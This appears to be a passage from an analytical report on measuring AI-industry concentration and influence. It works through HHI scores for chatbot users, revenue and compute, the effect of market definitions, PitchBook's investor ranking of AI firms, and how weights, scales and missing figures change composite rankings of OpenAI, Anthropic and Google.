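The score for users is the hardest to interpret because the HHI works best when each purchase goes to one seller, and many people use several chatbots. In *Beyond Search*, Firullo (2026) tracked the browsing of participants in a study that began in 2025. About half of them used chatbots, and about 40% of those used more than one. If that held worldwide and each of these people used exactly two, the sum of all services' users would be 1.4 times the number of chatbot users. ChatGPT's 46.4% of the sum would then mean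 that about 65% of chatbot users use it. The participants may not be representative, but the calculation suggests that ChatGPT's reach is well above its published share. The overlap also suggests that many ChatGPT users already use another chatbot, so a high score is weaker evidence of power over them.

Comparing scores over time is safer than comparing them across measures. The HHI for website visits to the seven largest chatbots fell from about 5,580 in October 2025 to 3,970 a year later, according to Momentic's figures. The market became much less concentrated because Gemini and Claude grew. ChatGPT's visits fell by only 2% in that time, so OpenAI could influence people in almost as many visits as before.

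The HHI also doesn't show which chatbot is ahead. In Italy in September, Gemini had 44.8% of visits to these seven chatbots and ChatGPT had 43.5%, for an HHI of about 3,960. That is almost the same as the worldwide score for October, when ChatGPT had more than twice as many visits as Gemini.

### Where the market ends

The scores for revenue and compute are high largely because the calculation includes so few companies. The lowest possible score is 5,000 for two firms and 2,000 for five. Scoring only the five leading developers therefore always produces a highly concentrated market by the American definition, even if all five have equal shares.

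The concentration score changes little even when the revenue gap changes a lot. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's September sales are both counted gross, the companies are practically level and the score is 5,000. With the latest reported figures, Anthropic is 62% ahead, but the score rises only to 5,280.

Defining the market more broadly can reverse the conclusion about whether it is highly concentrated. In August, when the generative AI industry's revenue run rate was approaching $200 billion, Anthropic had roughly $65 billion of it and OpenAI $40 billion. Their shares of about 32.5% and 20% add some 1,460 points to the industry's concentration score. The score would exceed the threshold of 1,800 if any other company earned as much as OpenAI, but might fall below it if the remaining revenue was split among many small companies. Google doesn't report its AI revenue, which could settle the question.

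The effect is larger for compute. Epoch AI estimates that chips equal to 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025. Dividing each developer's compute by this total, instead of by the five developers' 6.13 million, reduces OpenAI's share from 28% to 11%. The five then add only about 325 points:

10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.3² + 3.9² ≈ 325

Including the other users would raise the score, but only to about 970 even if all the remaining chips belonged to users as large as OpenAI. Epoch AI's estimate of the world total assumes that new chips take three months to start running. If they take six, the world total falls to 12 million and the five developers add about 580 points to the score, which is still low.

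Suppose Anthropic and SpaceXAI proposed to merge, and an official used compute shares to judge the deal. If the official counted only the five developers, the merger would raise the HHI by about 390 points to 2,600, enough to presume that it would harm competition. The same merger would raise the HHI by only 58 points if the official counted all the world's compute, well below the level that triggers that presumption.

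Competition agencies usually draw a market's boundary by asking what customers would switch to if a product became slightly worse or more expensive. People who ask ChatGPT which washing machine to buy could search Google instead, so for that purpose the two compete. In late 2025, ChatGPT had 89% of chatbot sessions by Graphite's estimate, but only 20% of a wider total that combined web searches with chatbot sessions seeking information. Google had 71% of the wider total. Widening the boundary lowers the concentration score from about 8,000 to about 5,450 and puts Google in the lead. These figures are only an illustration, since Graphite has dropped the comparison.

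A market boundary can also leave out a country's main products. The seven chatbots that Momentic tracks don't include Doubao and other Chinese assistants that are larger in China. DeepSeek had 73.2% of Chinese visits to those seven, which would make the HHI about 5,700, but that score is almost useless as a measure of concentration in China.

The companies to include in a concentration score for compute depend on the concern. The five developers are a reasonable group for measuring how evenly computing power is spread among the companies most likely to build frontier models. They are unsuitable for judging whether anyone could cut off the supply, because most of them use chips rather than sell access to them. A score based on who owns the world's chips would be better for that. Google's quarter of the total adds 625 points to such a score, and the five largest owners, which together held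 71%, add at least about 1,150, including Google's 625.

A low score for the world's compute may not last either. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading developers that together hold a fifth of the world's compute and whose stock grows a third faster than everyone else's. They would hold about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. If they held equal shares, their contribution to the HHI would rise from 200 to 800 and then to 3,200. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and chip production may not keep up with such growth.

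The agencies can use a simpler method, counting the significant competitors, when market shares are hard to measure or a clear gap separates the main competitors from the rest. This method suits frontier AI quite well. For example, the Pentagon could drop Claude because it had three other suppliers, whatever their market shares.

### How PitchBook scores AI companies

Combined rankings raise different problems, which a published example makes clearer. Rolfes (2026), in *Ranking the AI Giants*, scored five companies for PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private companies to investors. The result, called the AI Business Quality score, is a weighted average of five marks out of ten:

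| Quality | Weight | Databricks | Anthropic | xAI | OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital efficiency | 20% | 9 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Revenue quality | 25% | 9 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Computing independence | 15% | 8 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Governance | 20% | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Durability of its advantages | 20% | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| **Overall score** | | **8.7** | **7.4** | **5.4** | **4.8** | **2.3** |

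The top-ranked company, Databricks, mainly sells software for storing and analysing data, and the lowest-ranked, Safe Superintelligence, is a research company with no revenue. Google, Meta and Amazon are missing because the ranking is for people choosing private companies to invest in, and nobody can buy a share of Google's AI work alone. Rolfes also suggests how much of a portfolio to put into each company, including 8% for Databricks, 6% for Anthropic and 2% for OpenAI.

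That purpose makes the score unsuitable as a measure of influence, and in one case the score moves in the wrong direction. Capital efficiency is mainly revenue divided by all the money a company has raised. When OpenAI raised $110 billion in February, this ratio fell from 0.31 to 0.11 and OpenAI's overall score dropped by 0.4 points. An investor may reasonably dislike a company that needs so much money, but the $110 billion also let OpenAI buy more chips and serve more people for free, which would normally increase its influence.

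Revenue quality has a similar problem. Rolfes values one dollar of Anthropic's revenue at about $2.20 of OpenAI's, because more of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, its customers' spending grows faster and its contracts are longer. Someone interested in public opinion might give more weight to OpenAI's many individual subscribers. Anthropic's October prospectus also showed that its contracts were weaker than Rolfes had assumed in March.

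No choice of weights could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, which scores at least as high on all five qualities. Even if Anthropic's revenue quality fell from 9 to 5, its overall score would be 6.4, still above OpenAI's 4.8. xAI's lead over OpenAI does depend on the weights, because it comes mostly from xAI's data centres. If Rolfes had left out computing independence and kept the other weights in proportion, OpenAI would have led by 4.76 to 4.71.

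### OpenAI and Anthropic on one scale

A ranking meant to measure influence might combine users, revenue and compute. These have different units, so the first step is to put them on a common scale, for example by giving the leader 1 and the other company its fraction of the leader's figure:

| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI, scaled | Anthropic, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 1.1 billion | 245 million | 1 | 0.22 |
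| Run-rate revenue | $50 billion | $81 billion | 0.62 | 1 |
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 1 | 0.68 |

With equal weights, OpenAI scores 0.87 and Anthropic 0.64. But nothing requires the weights to be equal. Let revenue have a weight of w, and let users and compute share the rest equally. The scores are then:

OpenAI: 0.62w + (1 − w) = 1 − 0.38w

Anthropic: w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45 + 0.55w

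OpenAI leads unless w, the weight on revenue, is above about 0.59, in which case Anthropic leads. Someone who cares mainly about which company businesses will pay could defend a weight that high, but it would be strange in a ranking of influence over the public.

The choice of scale matters as much as the weights. Going from no users to 100 million probably increases a developer's influence more than going from a billion to 1.1 billion. A logarithmic scale allows for this by treating each tenfold increase as equal. On this scale, 1.1 billion users becomes 9.04 and Anthropic's 245 million becomes 8.39, so Anthropic's score for users rises from 0.22 to 0.93. Anthropic then takes the lead once revenue has about 34% of the weight. With equal weights, OpenAI scores 0.872 and Anthropic 0.871, which is practically a tie.

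The unit used to count users also affects this result. Counting users in millions before taking logarithms gives figures of 3.04 and 2.39 and lowers Anthropic's score from 0.93 to 0.79. Anthropic then needs a revenue weight of 41% to lead, even though the number of users hasn't changed.

Another common method scores the best company 1 and the worst 0 on each indicator. With only two companies, even a small lead produces scores of 1 and 0, and Anthropic overtakes the other company at 50%. Adding SpaceXAI, which has less compute than either, would raise Anthropic's compute score from 0 to about 0.5 even though nothing at Anthropic had changed.

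The inputs are also from different times. The user figures are for May 2026 and the compute figures for December 2025, while OpenAI's revenue is for September and Anthropic's for the end of October. Anthropic's revenue is gross and OpenAI's is net. Correcting the revenue figures makes a large difference:

| Version of the calculation | Revenue weight above which Anthropic leads |
|---|---|
| As first worked out | 59% |
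| September revenue for both companies | 65% |
| September revenue, both counted gross | 97% |
| Users on a logarithmic scale, counted individually | 34% |
| Users on a logarithmic scale, counted in millions | 41% |
| Best company scores 1 and worst scores 0 | 50% |

The 97% depends on OpenAI's unexplained $70 billion gross figure, so it is less reliable than the others. Most of the remaining versions favour OpenAI at equal weights, but the logarithmic version is so close that a small correction to any input could reverse it. Newer compute figures might reverse it, because Anthropic has probably narrowed the gap since December.

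### Missing figures for Google and Meta

Google would be a strong competitor in this ranking, but its AI revenue is unknown. By the same scaling, it scores 0.60 for Gemini's 662 million users and 0.91 for DeepMind's compute. What happens next depends on how the person making the ranking fills the gap:

- Averaging the two known scores gives Google 0.75, which puts it between OpenAI and Anthropic.
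- Counting the missing revenue as zero gives it 0.50, which puts it last.
- If Google's AI run rate were above about $98 billion, Google would come first. It would set the scale for revenue, which would push OpenAI's score down as well.

Nobody outside Google can say which is closest to the truth. The compute score is also uncertain because it depends on a guess about DeepMind's share of Google's chips.

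Meta is even harder to score because its number of users depends on what counts as using Meta AI. Tech Digest's figure of under 5% of the assistant market implies fewer than about 120 million users, or a score of at most 0.11. The billion monthly users that Meta claimed in 2025 would give it 0.91. Rolfes avoided such problems by leaving out large companies, but a ranking of influence would then omit Google, which can show its model's answers to most people who search the web.

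### Linked indicators and flattering ones

Users, revenue and compute each help a developer get more of the other two, so adding the three scores can count one success three times.

Including several measures of the same thing makes this worse. Suppose someone adds sessions to the example as a fourth indicator with equal weight. Half the weight then goes to audience size, and because ChatGPT has 81% of sessions and Claude less than 10%, OpenAI's lead grows from 0.24 to about 0.40. Adding Ramp's count of paying businesses and Menlo's estimate of business spending on models instead also sounds reasonable, but it gives three-fifths of the weight to payments, where Anthropic is strong, and OpenAI's lead shrinks to about 0.04.

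Statisticians can give less weight to indicators that rise and fall together. But they need enough cases to measure how closely the indicators are related, and five developers are far too few.

The companies also influence which indicators are available. OpenAI has published its weekly users and its total computing power, two measures on which it compares well, while Anthropic has announced its revenue run rate but not its number of users. This isn't dishonest, since companies have no duty to publish unflattering numbers, but a ranking built only from announcements will tend to include each company's strengths and leave out its weaknesses.

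If a ranking fills each missing figure with the average of a company's other scores, a developer can score higher by withholding a bad figure. Using outside estimates for missing figures reduces this problem. Choosing the indicators and weights before looking at the results stops the author from adjusting them until a favourite comes first.

### One score or several columns

A single score has advantages. Most readers of a table with ten indicators will combine them anyway, often giving too much weight to the first row or the largest number. A published formula shows the weights, so a critic can change one and see the effect. Anyone can check Rolfes's marks and recalculate the order, which would be impossible if PitchBook had only called Anthropic a better business than OpenAI. Scoring by a fixed method also makes it easier to follow changes over several years.

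Scores work best when people agree on their purpose. PitchBook's readers want to know where to invest, so it makes sense to ask how much a weak point should count against a strong one. People who ask about influence don't share a purpose in this way. Someone worried about elections and someone worried about software prices would reasonably choose different weights.

An average also lets strength on one indicator make up for weakness on another, which can hide the most worrying cases. A laboratory might have twice OpenAI's compute but no customers, because it keeps its models for its own researchers. In a ranking with OpenAI and Anthropic, it would score 1 for compute and 0 for users and revenue, an average of 0.33. It would come last by a wide margin, although it might be the company that a government most needed to inspect.

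Separate columns keep that laboratory's compute visible. They also show that Google's AI revenue is missing and that one figure is from December and another from October. But a table rarely produces an overall winner, which may frustrate readers who need a decision.

Some decisions need a clear rule but not a combined score. A law could set a separate limit for each indicator and cover any developer that exceeds at least one. For example, it might cover every developer with more than 500 million users or more than a million H100-equivalents. A developer with no customers would then be covered if its compute exceeded the limit. Legislators would still have to agree on the limits, but they would not have to decide how to weigh users against chips.
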